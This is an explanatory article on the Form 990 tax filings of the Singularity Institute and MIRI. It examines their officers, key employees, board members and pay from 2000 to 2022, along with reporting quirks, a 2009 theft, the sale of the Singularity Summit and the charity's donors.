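# Officers and key staff of the Singularity Institute and MIRI in their Form 990 filings

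## What is a Form 990, and what does it say about who runs a charity?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research charity concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence smarter than humans. It was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or the Singularity Institute, until February 2013, according to *Transparency and Financials*, the web page where MIRI posts its accounts. The same legal entity filed the Form 990 returns under both names, with one federal tax number, 58-2565917. These returns are the main public record of who has held posts at the organisation and what it paid them.

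Form 990 is a yearly information return that most US organisations exempt from income tax must send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, with details of their finances, governance and pay. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require the full form from those with gross receipts of at least $200,000 or total assets of at least $500,000. An organisation below both thresholds may file the shorter Form 990-EZ, as the Singularity Institute did in several early years, and one that normally takes in $50,000 or less need only send an electronic notice. Until tax year 2010, the thresholds for the full form were $500,000 in receipts and $1.25 million in assets, according to the 2010 edition of the instructions.

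Section 6104 of the tax code makes the returns public. A charity must let anyone inspect its return for three years, and must either supply copies on request or post the return online during that time. Copies usually remain available much longer. The main exception is donors' names, which a charity like MIRI can withhold. The IRS warns filers that some people use the form as "their primary or sole source of information" about an organisation. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury. A charity that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption.

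### Who gets a row in the table

Part VII of the form is a table of names, titles, average weekly hours and pay. People are listed because of their position, their pay, or both.

Form 990 always lists directors and officers, even if they earn nothing. A director is a voting member of the governing body, so a member of an advisory board without a vote does not count. An officer is someone elected or appointed to manage daily operations. Bylaws, board resolutions and state law mostly determine who the officers are, but the IRS also includes the top manager and whoever has ultimate responsibility for the charity's finances, whatever their titles. Anyone who held office for any part of the year counts as current, so a return can show two people in the same job if one replaced the other that year. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database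 of charity filings, shows two executive directors on MIRI's 2015 return, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares.

A key employee holds no office or board seat but carries similar weight. The IRS applies three tests in order:

1. The person's reportable compensation (roughly, taxable pay) must exceed $150,000.
2. The person must have influence over the whole organisation like an officer's, or manage a segment that makes up at least 10% of its activities, assets, income or expenses, or control at least 10% of its capital spending, operating budget or payroll.
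3. The person must be among the 20 best-paid employees who pass the first two tests.

High pay alone therefore does not make someone a key employee. In one of the IRS examples, a cardiologist and a radiologist at the same hospital both meet the pay test. Only the cardiologist is a key employee, because the cardiologist heads a department responsible for more than 10% of the hospital's income, while the radiologist supervises nobody and controls no budget.

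The form next lists the highest-compensated employees, meaning the five best-paid people above $100,000 who are not officers, directors or key employees. Because the list stops at five, a well-paid researcher can appear in one return and be missing from the next without leaving or taking a pay cut, so an absence is very weak evidence that someone left. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, is listed at $144,000 in 2019 and $143,881 in 2021, but is not listed in 2020. The fifth-best-paid employee on the 2019 list earned $124,500. In 2020 fifth place went to Evan Hubinger, at $149,942. If Fallenstein's pay held steady through 2020, it was about $6,000 too low for the list. The returns don't show whether it did, or whether Fallenstein worked there all year.

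The form's box for "former" staff would not have helped here, because a person who falls out of the top five while still on the payroll does not count as a former highest-compensated employee. However, someone who gave up an office within the past five years must stay in the table if they still earn more than $100,000 from the charity.

A Form 990 may not name every well-paid person at a charity. On the IRS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), MIRI reported 15 individuals with more than $100,000 in reportable compensation. Its table names only 11 people above that amount, so at least four others are unnamed.

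Part VI covers governance and gives more information about who makes decisions. For 2024, MIRI reported five voting board members, three of them independent, and 28 employees. It stated that no committee had authority to act for the board. The board set the pay of officers and directors by discussion and vote after reviewing industry salary comparisons, and members with a conflict of interest recused themselves. The form shows who had a vote and who held a title, but not whose views prevailed in disagreements about research.

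### What counts as pay

Part VII divides pay between two main columns. Reportable compensation is the pay that appears, or should appear, on a person's US tax forms, which are Form W-2 for wages and Form 1099 for contractors' fees. Other compensation is an estimate of the rest, such as employer retirement contributions, health benefits and pay deferred to a later year. A charity may leave out an item of other compensation worth less than $10,000, but it must include retirement and health benefits of any size.

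If the two columns add up to more than $150,000 for anyone in the table, the charity must also complete Schedule J, which splits that person's pay into base, bonus, other reportable pay, deferred pay and untaxed benefits. The $10,000 exception does not apply to Schedule J, so a person's total there can correctly be higher than in Part VII, though the difference can also come from an error. In the IRS return for 2024, Soares, by then MIRI's president, has $10,635 of other compensation in Part VII and $30,635 in Schedule J. Small benefits totaling exactly $20,000 could explain the gap, but a typing error seems more likely. MIRI left the explanatory part of the schedule blank.

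Form 990s become public long after the payments they report. File.Business' *Form 990* explains that a charity reporting by calendar year must file by 15 May of the following year, but can get an automatic six-month extension. MIRI tends to use nearly all of it. Its officers signed the 2024 return on 7 November 2025, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page on the charity-data site Siviq, dates the 2018 filing to 13 November 2019. A salary paid in January 2024 therefore stayed out of public view for about 22 months. Audited accounts come out sooner. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* was on its website by August 2026, while the newest return in ProPublica's list is still the one for 2024. But audited accounts give totals and have no table of named staff.

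### Where the returns are

In November 2024, the transparency page on MIRI's website listed a return for every year from 2000 to 2022, and the site also hosts the 2024 return. ProPublica's collection starts a year later, with 2001, and continues to 2024, but its page lists individuals and their pay only from 2014 onward. For 2010 to 2013 the page gives financial totals without names, and for 2001 to 2009 it has only documents to download.

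A search of the extracted data for an officer from 2005 will therefore find nothing, even though the filing may name that person. The older filings have to be read one by one. The IRS redesigned the form for tax year 2008 and introduced new definitions of officer and key employee, so the same label may be defined differently in a 2006 return and a 2012 return.

### The finance chief who seems to earn nothing

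Jimmy Rintjema, MIRI's treasurer and chief financial officer, has $0 of reportable compensation and $117,221 of other compensation in the 2024 return. The year before, the figures were $0 and $84,807. Anyone who looks only at reportable compensation will think Rintjema is a volunteer. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, for example, can give that impression because it lists Rintjema's compensation as $0.

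The explanation is probably in Schedule F, which covers activities outside the United States. MIRI reported spending $117,221 on one independent contractor elsewhere in North America for "comprehensive administrative services" that included finances, budgeting, bookkeeping and human resources. MIRI does not name the contractor in the schedule, but the link to Rintjema is a strong inference because the amounts match to the dollar and the duties are those of a finance chief.

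If this is right, the $117,221 is ordinary pay for work and has little to do with benefits. It may also be in the wrong column. The IRS tells charities to treat a foreign person's cash pay as reportable compensation when it does not have to go on any of the usual US tax forms. MIRI may have assumed that without a US tax form, it had nothing to report in that column. Either way, anyone checking whether an officer is unpaid needs to read both columns.

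### The executive pay that seems to double

The totals can be even more misleading. ProPublica's "Executive Compensation" figure for MIRI went from $1,312,328 in 2023 to $3,132,826 in 2024, an apparent rise of 139% in a year when the institute spent almost $5 million more than it took in.

The label is ProPublica's. On the form, the line covers "current officers, directors, trustees, and key employees". The inclusion of key employees matters a good deal because the line for everyone else's wages fell by nearly as much as this one rose.

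| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, directors, trustees and key employees ("executive compensation") | $1,312,328 | $3,132,826 | +$1,820,498 |
| Other salaries and wages | $2,810,326 | $1,173,478 | −$1,636,848 |
| The two lines together | $4,122,654 | $4,306,304 | +$183,650 |
| All staff costs, including benefits and payroll taxes | $4,760,716 | $4,895,175 | +$134,459 |
| Officers' own pay, added up from Part VII | $1,211,013 | $1,449,877 | +$238,864 |

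Most of the $1.8 million jump in the "executive" line reflects a change of category rather than higher pay for executives. The two wage lines together rose by about 4%, and total staff costs by less than 3%. Those totals alone would also fit a cut in researchers' pay that funded raises for executives, but the officers' own figures rule that out. Their combined pay, including other compensation and Rintjema's fees, rose by about 20%, which is less than a quarter of a million dollars. In 2024 the "executive" line exceeds everything the officers received by about $1.68 million.

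Most of that excess must be the pay of people who were not executives. MIRI's 2024 table lists seven staff who were neither officers nor directors, two more than the limit for highest-compensated employees. Either MIRI classed at least two of them as key employees, or it named more people than it had to. All seven earned more than $150,000, which is the first test for a key employee. Their reportable pay came to $1.45 million, or $1.89 million with other compensation, which is enough to account for the excess. Whoever prepared the return most likely included the pay of most or all of the seven in the top line.

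The 2023 figure was already slightly mixed, since it matches, to within a dollar, the reportable pay of four officers plus Fallenstein, who held no office. From 2016 to 2022, the line equals the full pay of MIRI's three paid officers, including other compensation, to within a dollar. A chart of "executive compensation" over those nine years would therefore combine three different measures. The only safe way to follow what MIRI's leaders earned is to add up their individual rows in Part VII.

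## Who ran the Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2012, and what were they paid?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to its 2011 strategic plan. Yudkowsky worked there throughout the period, but Michael Vassar ran it as president from 2009 until late 2011, and Luke Muehlhauser took over as executive director in November 2011. Yudkowsky earned more than Vassar.

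There is little evidence on individual pay. Most of what follows about individuals comes from people who read the returns at the time, or from the institute's staff. The most thorough reader was Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor who reviewed the filings for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an article on the discussion site LessWrong. Reinhart had no data for 2000 or 2001. For 2010 to 2012, ProPublica gives only a yearly total for the pay of all officers, directors and key employees. The table below therefore lists only the people whose posts are known from these and other sources, and is not a full list of officers and directors for any year.

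| Tax year | Return | Known officers and directors | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | Form not known | None confirmed | Not known |
| 2002–2004 | 990-EZ | Yudkowsky | Research grants |
| 2005 | 990 | Yudkowsky | Research grants |
| 2006–2007 | 990 | Yudkowsky | Salary, about $74,000 in 2007 (calculated) |
| 2008 | 990-EZ | Yudkowsky | Salary, about $89,000 (calculated) |
| 2009 | 990 | Yudkowsky, Vassar | $95,550 and about $52,000 |
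| 2010 | 990 | Yudkowsky, Vassar | $201,200 for everyone on the line |
| 2011 | 990 | Yudkowsky, Vassar, Muehlhauser | $293,547 for everyone on the line |
| 2012 | 990 | Muehlhauser, Vassar (board only), probably Yudkowsky | $239,592 for everyone on the line |

The figures for 2007 and 2008 work backwards from the 2009 salary, using the percentage raises in Reinhart's first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011).

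### From research grants to a salary

Yudkowsky reported in an early announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that the institute had become a public charity and could accept tax-deductible donations. At that point, the institute was analyzing "seed AI" (AI designed to understand and improve itself), goals that would make such an AI benevolent, and the "Singularity" that might follow. It was also starting to promote these ideas to other AI researchers.

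From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants, whose stated purpose was work "of unique relevance and value" to the Singularity or to AI. Reinhart reports a note in the returns that no public funds went into the grants because Yudkowsky was also an officer. "Public funds" here seems to mean donations from the general public rather than government money, since the note gives Yudkowsky's position as the reason. If so, the institute was trying to avoid appearing to collect donations and hand them to an insider.

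In 2006 the institute began to report its main officers' pay as salary. Officer pay and donations both jumped that year. The officer-pay line alone makes the increase in pay look too large, because Yudkowsky's earlier income was listed under grants.

Reinhart's text does not name an executive director from before Vassar's time or give a salary for one.

### What Reinhart found

Reinhart was not affiliated with the institute and had never donated to it. He examined its revenue, expenses, large donors, officer pay and annual conference, and found two filing errors.

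Two balances in the returns are inconsistent. The 2004 return has a year-end balance of $32,445.76 that should be $32,450.41, a trivial difference of $4.65 (not $4.86, as Reinhart states). The 2006 return starts the year with $95,105, although the previous figures imply $165,284, a gap of $70,179. According to Reinhart, the 2005 return left most of that year's programme costs, about $72,000, out of the balance calculation, which is close to the gap but does not match it exactly. Reinhart concluded that no money was missing, because the later returns add up.

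Reinhart called the use of funds "highly efficient", judged the finances sound, and decided to donate more than originally planned. But Reinhart had reservations about the institute's dependence on a few rich donors and about its reserves, which would not have covered a year of spending. In 2007, three people, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. Reinhart suggested that the institute move somewhere cheaper, save more, itemise programme costs and tell donors more about the researchers' work.

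Reinhart praised the institute for cutting officer pay while expanding its programmes, but total pay for officers, directors and key employees then rose by 46% in 2011, from $201,200 to $293,547.

### Vassar's presidency and the salaries of 2011

*Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls Vassar the institute's president. One commenter on Reinhart's article put Vassar's salary at $52,000 and complained that it was too low for New York or San Francisco. It is unclear how many hours a week this paid for, because Reinhart's first draft has both Vassar and Yudkowsky reporting 60, but another commenter, citing a page of the 2009 return, gives 40 for Vassar.

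In February 2011, staff disclosed more salaries to Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. The notes Karnofsky (2011) published list Yudkowsky at $80,000 a year, Vassar at $60,000, the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, at around $50,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon at $36,000. Some junior researchers received room and board plus $1,500 a month, and others received only room and board.

The notes describe these figures as rough. Staff also estimated total spending at about $500,000 a year, compared with $644,669 on the 2010 return. They estimated income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, while the return lists $914,898.

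The salaries fit the 2010 return fairly well. Yudkowsky, Vassar and Willey would come to $190,000, and adding Salamon makes $226,000. The return's total for officers, $201,200, lies between the two. The return lists nothing under other salaries and wages, so Salamon's pay was either in the officers' total or in some other category, such as contractors' fees. The 2011 total is harder to explain because it is about $67,500 more than all four salaries combined, and two months of a new executive director's pay would cover only a small part of that. There must have been raises, or more people included in the total.

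### The extra month in 2009

Yudkowsky's reported pay rose 7.8% to $95,550 in 2009, but he told Reinhart that he had not received a raise. He said that the payroll company, Paychex, had mistakenly paid his January 2010 salary in the 2009 tax year, and that his actual pay had been roughly constant from 2008 to 2010.

Thirteen months' pay in one year is 8.3% more than twelve, which is close to the reported increase and supports this explanation. If this explanation is right, the true annual salary was about $88,000, somewhat more than the $84,000 that Yudkowsky had said "sounds right" when commenting on the draft.

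If the explanation is correct, the 2010 return should show only eleven months' pay for Yudkowsky, as Reinhart pointed out. That would be about $81,000, very close to the $80,000 figure that staff gave Karnofsky. The officers' total for 2010 is consistent with either eleven or twelve months' pay. Subtracting $81,000 leaves about $120,000 for the other officers, and subtracting a full year's $88,000 leaves $113,000. Either amount would cover Vassar and Willey at their 2011 salaries, with a little left over. The correction is probably right, but confirming it would require Yudkowsky's entry in the 2010 return.

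### Was Yudkowsky paid too much?

The argument on LessWrong began when Reinhart's draft counted Yudkowsky's 2009 wages twice. The 2009 return lists $83,934 in its breakdown of spending by programme, next to a description of the "Sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, which he finished that year. The same wages appear again in the table of officers' pay, but Reinhart treated the $83,934 as a bonus on top of the salary, for a total of about $180,000. In the comments on *SIAI Fundraising*, one past donor called this "the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI". Reinhart apologised for the mistake.

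The real salary was still more than the $70,000 or so that Reinhart had expected. Reinhart defended it by saying that Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more as a software developer in private industry. One commenter had seen no sign that Yudkowsky was an especially good programmer, but thought the salary was probably reasonable anyway to keep him happy. Another replied that the fair comparison was with what Yudkowsky would earn after a decade in the software industry.

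The harshest critic thought the salary was inconsistent with Yudkowsky's beliefs. Yudkowsky was asking people to give up part of their income because the survival of humanity might depend on it. The critic argued that someone who really believed that would accept less pay, live in a smaller home or leave Silicon Valley, and let the institute spend the difference on more researchers. Yudkowsky had said that the salary roughly matched the cost of living for two people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that he was saving none of it for retirement.

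Much of the dispute was about whether the institute needed to be in such an expensive place, and neither side had evidence about the institute itself. A defender pointed to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and was receiving millions in donations and grants within a year or two of moving from Florida to San Francisco. The critic answered that a donor like Thiel could afford to fly, and that the institute mostly produced philosophical essays, which people can write anywhere.

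Yudkowsky defended his pay by saying that he was "on the critical path" for the institute's mission and that a lower salary would mean spending time and energy on getting by with less. If all went well, he said, "future intergalactic civilizations would look back and think this was incredibly stupid". He said of his spending, "My salary is my own, to do with as I wish."

Apart from the reference to intergalactic civilizations, this is an ordinary argument about productivity, and a decent one. If an organisation depends on one person's work, it makes little sense to save a few thousand dollars by using up that person's time. But the argument sets no upper limit on pay, and it works only if the research is that important, which Karnofsky questioned. In the February 2011 conversation, Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but saw few impressive achievements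 and was "a pretty long way from sold" on the team and its approach.

The potential saving was also small. Paying Yudkowsky the same $60,000 as Vassar would have saved about $20,000 a year, equal to 3% of the institute's 2010 spending or a little over half of Salamon's salary.

### The theft and the new board

On its return, the institute reported $118,803 stolen in 2009 and described the loss as misappropriation of assets by a contractor. The loss was more than Yudkowsky's salary and almost a fifth of that year's gross receipts, which Willey told Karnofsky were $631,794.

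Vassar emailed supporters about the theft in December 2009, writing that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it, and that the pending legal case limited what it could say. In spring 2011 the criminal case was still open and the institute had recovered little of the money, according to comments on *SIAI Fundraising*. Several commenters asked how one contractor could have taken so much. They were told that the job required access to the accounts and that the controls on this access had "obviously" been insufficient.

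The institute then tightened its controls. By 2011 only the president and the chief operating officer could move money, as far as the same commenter knew. Board members could watch the bank accounts online and reviewed transactions at monthly meetings. The board had also changed. According to a comment on Reinhart's final article, its five members were Vassar, Yudkowsky and three unnamed recent major donors.

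These details come from informal comments, and one commenter admitted not knowing all the controls. If they are accurate, the donors on the board could outvote the two staff members, including on pay. That would have been a useful safeguard, since Reinhart found nothing in the returns about how the institute reviewed salaries.

### Muehlhauser takes over

Sources disagree slightly about when Vassar resigned as president. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 2012, but MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), in which Muehlhauser thanks Vassar, dates the resignation to "more than one year ago". The newsletter is the better source, and its date fits Muehlhauser's appointment in November 2011. Vassar left to join a company called Panacea Research but stayed on the institute's board. The newsletter calls Vassar the former CEO, although the title at the time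 was president.

Muehlhauser's pay for 2011 and 2012 is not public in digital form. The first figure under his name in ProPublica's data is $67,000, for 2014.

Officer pay fell by 18% in Muehlhauser's first full year, while other salaries rose from $27,083 to $188,729. Total wages rose by about a third, and the share paid to officers and key employees fell from 92% to 56%. Vassar's departure would explain some of the fall in officer pay, and the institute may have hired more non-senior staff. It may also have reclassified some existing staff, as MIRI appears to have done in 2024.

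### The Singularity Summit and its sale

In these years the institute's largest source of income after donations was the Singularity Summit, an annual science and technology conference it founded in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page describes a two-day event with about 25 speakers. The institute's programme revenue came from the Summit, at least until Reinhart's article.

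| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme revenue | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 | $1,203 |
| Share of all revenue | 17.4% | 29.8% | 18.1% | 0.1% |
| Donations | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 |
| Sales of assets | $0 | $0 | $332,324 | $365,806 |

The Summit's revenue rose by 78% in 2011, while donations fell by 12%. But the conference was expensive to run, and staff told Karnofsky that it was only slightly profitable. It therefore paid for very little research directly, and its main value was publicity and contacts, including with donors.

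On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012), a Californian organisation that teaches business and government leaders about new technology, announced that it had bought the Summit. It also acquired the Singularity Institute's brand and web address, so the institute had to find a new name. The two had been in talks since late 2011.

The $332,324 in asset sales that the institute reported for 2012 very likely came mostly or entirely from the deal, though the evidence is indirect because neither side published a price. The deal closed that year, and the institute had no asset sales in 2010 or 2011. In January 2013 Muehlhauser described the proceeds as "a sizable chunk of funding". Without the $332,324, the institute's 2012 surplus of $319,847 would have been a loss of about $12,000.

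The source of the $365,806 for 2013 is less certain. It could be a second instalment, which would bring the total to $698,130, but the same line on the form also includes gains and losses on investments and other property. In 2014 that line shows a loss of $129,329, which cannot be a payment for a conference, so MIRI was selling something else by then and may already have been doing so in 2013. The accountant's review reports for 2012 and 2013, which MIRI lists on its website, are the most likely place to find an answer.

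The conference income disappears from the returns, and Muehlhauser explained why in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that the institute had mostly worked on building a movement for 12 years, and now had enough supporters, and enough potential researchers among them, to spend a much larger share of its money on research. Most of the proceeds from the sale would go into a separate fund for a team working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, rather than to daily operations.

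The change also affected the staff. Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, moved to Michigan and left the institute at the end of 2012. Salamon left to run the Center for Applied Rationality, a new charity that took over the institute's training courses. Less than two years earlier, staff had given Karnofsky the salaries of four people. Of those four, only Yudkowsky still worked at the institute.

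## Who ran MIRI from 2013 to 2022, and who was paid most?

Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI as executive director until 2015, when Nate Soares took over. Soares kept that title through 2020 and appears as president from 2021. Malo Bourgon appears as chief operating officer from 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the highest-paid officer in every year for which there are individual figures. But from 2018 onward, an employee who held no office was paid the most at MIRI, and in 2021 that employee earned more than four times as much as Soares.

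ProPublica has these figures for reportable compensation:

| Tax year | Yudkowsky (director and secretary) | Muehlhauser (executive director) | Soares (executive director; president from 2021) | Bourgon (chief operating officer and treasurer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 2014 | $103,120 | $67,000 | – | – |
| 2015 | $112,040 | $27,083 | $66,250 | – |
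| 2016 | $122,490 | – | $70,000 | $76,394 |
| 2017 | $125,000 | – | $70,000 | $79,411 |
| 2018 | $125,000 | – | $93,333 | $78,891 |
| 2019 | $147,697 | – | $128,290 | $98,138 |
| 2020 | $149,829 | – | $129,935 | $99,896 |
| 2021 | $166,490 | – | $129,916 | $108,186 |
| 2022 | $188,233 | – | $166,575 | $146,510 |

The extracted data for 2013 give only a total of $221,132 for officers, directors and key employees; the names are in the return itself. The 2014 total, $184,805, equals the combined pay and benefits of Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Since the 2013 total is $36,327 higher, either one of them earned more that year or the total included a third person.

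### The 2015 handover

Muehlhauser's $27,083 for 2015 equals five months' pay at $65,000 a year, which is close to his $67,000 for the year before. That suggests a handover around the end of May.

Soares's $66,250 is too much for the seven months that remained. Seven months at the 2016 salary of $70,000 would come to about $41,000, so Soares must already have been on the payroll in another job. MIRI's *Our Team* page names Soares, a former Google software engineer, as the main author of most of the institute's technical research agenda, including a 2014 overview. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that the institute hired two research fellows that year, and Soares was probably one of them. Form 990 lists a person's pay for the whole year under a single title, so adding the two executive directors' rows overstates what MIRI paid for the post.

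The 2015 return's total for officers' pay, $197,733, equals the combined pay and benefits of Yudkowsky and Soares. It therefore leaves out Muehlhauser's $31,158, including benefits, which was most likely counted under other salaries.

Timelines Wiki credits Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. Soares had signed the 2014 return as executive director by 26 October 2015, according to Siviq's copy.

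Bourgon joined MIRI in 2012 as a program management analyst, shortly after a master's degree in engineering. The 2016 return is the first with a row for Bourgon. Siviq's copy of the 2015 return shows that Bourgon signed it as treasurer in November 2016, so the appointment probably dates from that year. The 2015 table lists no treasurer, although the form requires a row for whoever has ultimate responsibility for the finances. In 2014 the treasurer was Kevin Fischer, an unpaid board member.

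Bourgon earned more than the executive director, Soares, for two years. Soares's salary stayed at $70,000 in 2016 and 2017, then rose 83% to $128,290 with raises in 2018 and 2019.

### Why the secretary earned more than the executive director

Yudkowsky mainly did research and writing, although his titles suggest a board member who keeps the minutes. The accounts reflect this. In 2014 MIRI charged $122,001 of its officers' pay to its programmes and much less to management and fundraising. The amount charged to programmes was more than Yudkowsky's entire pay and benefits of $113,371. His work that year included *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that MIRI described in its review as "a surprisingly effective outreach tool".

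He earned 54% more than Muehlhauser in 2014 and 79% more than Soares in 2017. By 2022, after Soares's raises, the gap had narrowed to 13%.

MIRI's *Compensation Policy* sets three conditions for the pay of the chief executive, other officers and key employees. The board or a compensation committee must approve the pay without the participation of anyone who has a conflict of interest, use data on similar jobs at similar organisations, and keep written records made at the time.

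This is a reasonable procedure, but it doesn't explain why the secretary's salary was $103,120 and the executive director's was $67,000. The explanations attached to the returns for 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2022 repeat the policy almost word for word and give no comparison salary or organisation. Yudkowsky was a founder, researcher and novelist at a small charity, so comparable jobs would also have been hard to find.

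Working hours don't explain the gap either. Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a Siviq page that collects his entries from the returns, lists him at 60 hours a week for every year from 2014 to 2022. Soares and Bourgon are also listed at 60 in 2018 and 2022. These figures are rough at best. The 2022 return lists Duncan Sabien, an employee paid $158,459, at one hour a week. That would be about $3,000 an hour, so the entry is almost certainly a typing error.

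### The unpaid board

In 2014 the board had five voting members. Yudkowsky was the only one who was paid. The others were chairman Edwin Evans, Matthew Fallshaw, Fischer and the institute's former president, Michael Vassar. Muehlhauser, the executive director, answered to the board but had no seat on it, and he was paid less than Yudkowsky.

Vassar and Fischer do not appear after 2014. Anna Salamon, who had left the staff to run the Center for Applied Rationality, joined the board in 2015. The number of independent members fell from four to three that year, while the total stayed at five. Only four people in the 2015 table are listed as chairman or director, so the fifth voting member was probably Soares, whose title did not identify him as a board member until 2021. Blake Borgeson replaced Fallshaw between the 2017 and 2018 returns, and the same five people remained on the board through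 2022.

Evans, Salamon and Borgeson could outvote the two paid board members, Yudkowsky and Soares. If Yudkowsky and Soares both stayed out of decisions on officers' pay, the other three made them. The policy allows a compensation committee, but MIRI reported in 2018 and 2022 that no committee could act for the board.

The three were independent in a narrow sense. Salamon had worked alongside Yudkowsky for years. Evans is one of the institute's largest donors, with gifts of at least $500,000, according to MIRI. Evans had also helped fund a matching campaign of up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–2011. A large donor has good reason to watch a charity's spending, but may also be more committed to its founder than an outsider would be.

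### The employees who earned more than the officers

The tables in the returns list no employees other than officers through 2017, two in 2018, and five in each later year. The table below gives these employees' reportable compensation, and a dash means the person was not listed that year.

| Employee | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Kmett | $221,795 | $428,513 | $399,839 | $599,902 | – |
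| Scott Worley | – | – | $277,538 | $208,149 | $277,830 |
| Jason Gross | – | – | – | $207,569 | $249,841 |
| Benya Fallenstein | – | $144,000 | – | $143,881 | $207,903 |
| Jeremy Schlatter | – | – | $179,933 | – | – |
| Blake Jones | – | – | $171,089 | – | – |
| Duncan Sabien | – | – | – | – | $158,459 |
| Evan Hubinger | – | – | $149,942 | $149,942 | $149,922 |
| Colm O Riain | – | $129,040 | – | – | – |
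| Nicolas Tarleton | $104,917 | $128,333 | – | – | – |
| James Payor | – | $124,500 | – | – | – |

Kmett, a programmer known for work on the language Haskell, was the only listed employee who earned more than every officer in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 all five listed employees earned more than every officer, although Hubinger made only $113 more than Yudkowsky. The five earned about $1.18 million in total that year, three times the combined pay of the three paid officers.

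Counting benefits would put Yudkowsky back ahead of Hubinger in 2020, but the comparison may be unfair, because MIRI reported other compensation for every paid officer from 2018 to 2020 and none for any of these employees. MIRI spent $166,328 on employee benefits in 2018, not including payroll taxes, so it seems more likely to have left these employees' benefits out of the table than to have given them none.

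Kmett's pay is the hardest to interpret. If the 2019 rate already applied in 2018, the $221,795 for 2018 would be about six months' pay, and the total would have nearly doubled in 2019 because that was Kmett's first full year. Working a partial year doesn't explain the increase in 2021, when Kmett's pay rose by half to $599,902, or 4.6 times what Soares earned. The increase could have been a raise, a bonus or a payment for work in another year. Schedule J of the 2021 return separates base pay from bonuses and could help show which.

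Kmett is no longer listed in the table for 2022. The fifth-highest-paid employee that year earned $149,922, so if the return is complete, Kmett's pay must have fallen by at least $450,000. Kmett probably left, but the return doesn't confirm it.

MIRI gave all these people the title "Employee", so the returns don't show who did research, wrote software or did something else. Fallenstein and Gross have the title of research fellow in 2023. The cost figures also suggest that most of the hiring was for research. MIRI charged 54% of non-officers' wages to its programmes in 2014 and 91% in 2018.

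The compensation policy did not apply to these salaries. MIRI marked the listed employees as highest-compensated employees in 2018 and 2022, so it did not consider them key employees. The same must be true of Kmett in the years between, because the officers' total is too small to include a salary of that size. The policy therefore covered Bourgon's pay of $108,186 in 2021 but not the institute's largest salary. The board may have approved Kmett's pay anyway, but the policy did not require it to.

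Competition with software companies is a likely reason for the high pay, though MIRI's returns do not give a reason. MIRI did not match market pay for everyone, since Soares, who had worked at Google, ran the institute for $70,000.

### Where the money came from

The institute could not have afforded these employees in 2014, when it spent less than $1 million in total. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

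| Tax year | Revenue | Expenses | Officers' pay | Other wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 0.33 | 1.61 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 0.42 | 2.80 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 0.42 | 3.69 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 0.45 | 3.53 |
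| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 0.54 | 3.00 |

Between 2014 and 2020, expenses grew eightfold and other wages nearly fifteenfold, while officers' pay a little more than doubled. The number of employees rose from 8 in 2014 to 26 in 2018 and 32 in 2022.

MIRI's two big jumps in revenue came in 2017 and 2021, both boom years for cryptocurrency. Its list of donors who have given at least $500,000 includes an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2017, and another who gave in 2018 and 2021. It also includes Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, with no date. None of the entries has an amount, so it is unclear how much of the $5.8 million in contributions in 2017, or the $25.8 million in 2021, came from these donors.

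Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker associated with the foundation Good Ventures, was another large donor. By July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. That equals about a quarter of the $56 million in contributions that MIRI reported from 2014 to 2022. Contributions in 2021 made up 46% of that total.

Officers' pay did not follow revenue from year to year. It fell slightly in 2017, when revenue more than doubled, and rose by only 7% in 2021, when revenue more than tripled. In 2022 revenue fell by 93%, but the officers' total pay rose by 20%, with raises of 13% for Yudkowsky, 28% for Soares and 35% for Bourgon. MIRI could afford this because it had started the year with net assets of $29.6 million.

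Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, Siviq's profile of the institute, shows that donors had restricted how MIRI could use $14.0 million of that, up from $424,083 at the end of 2018.

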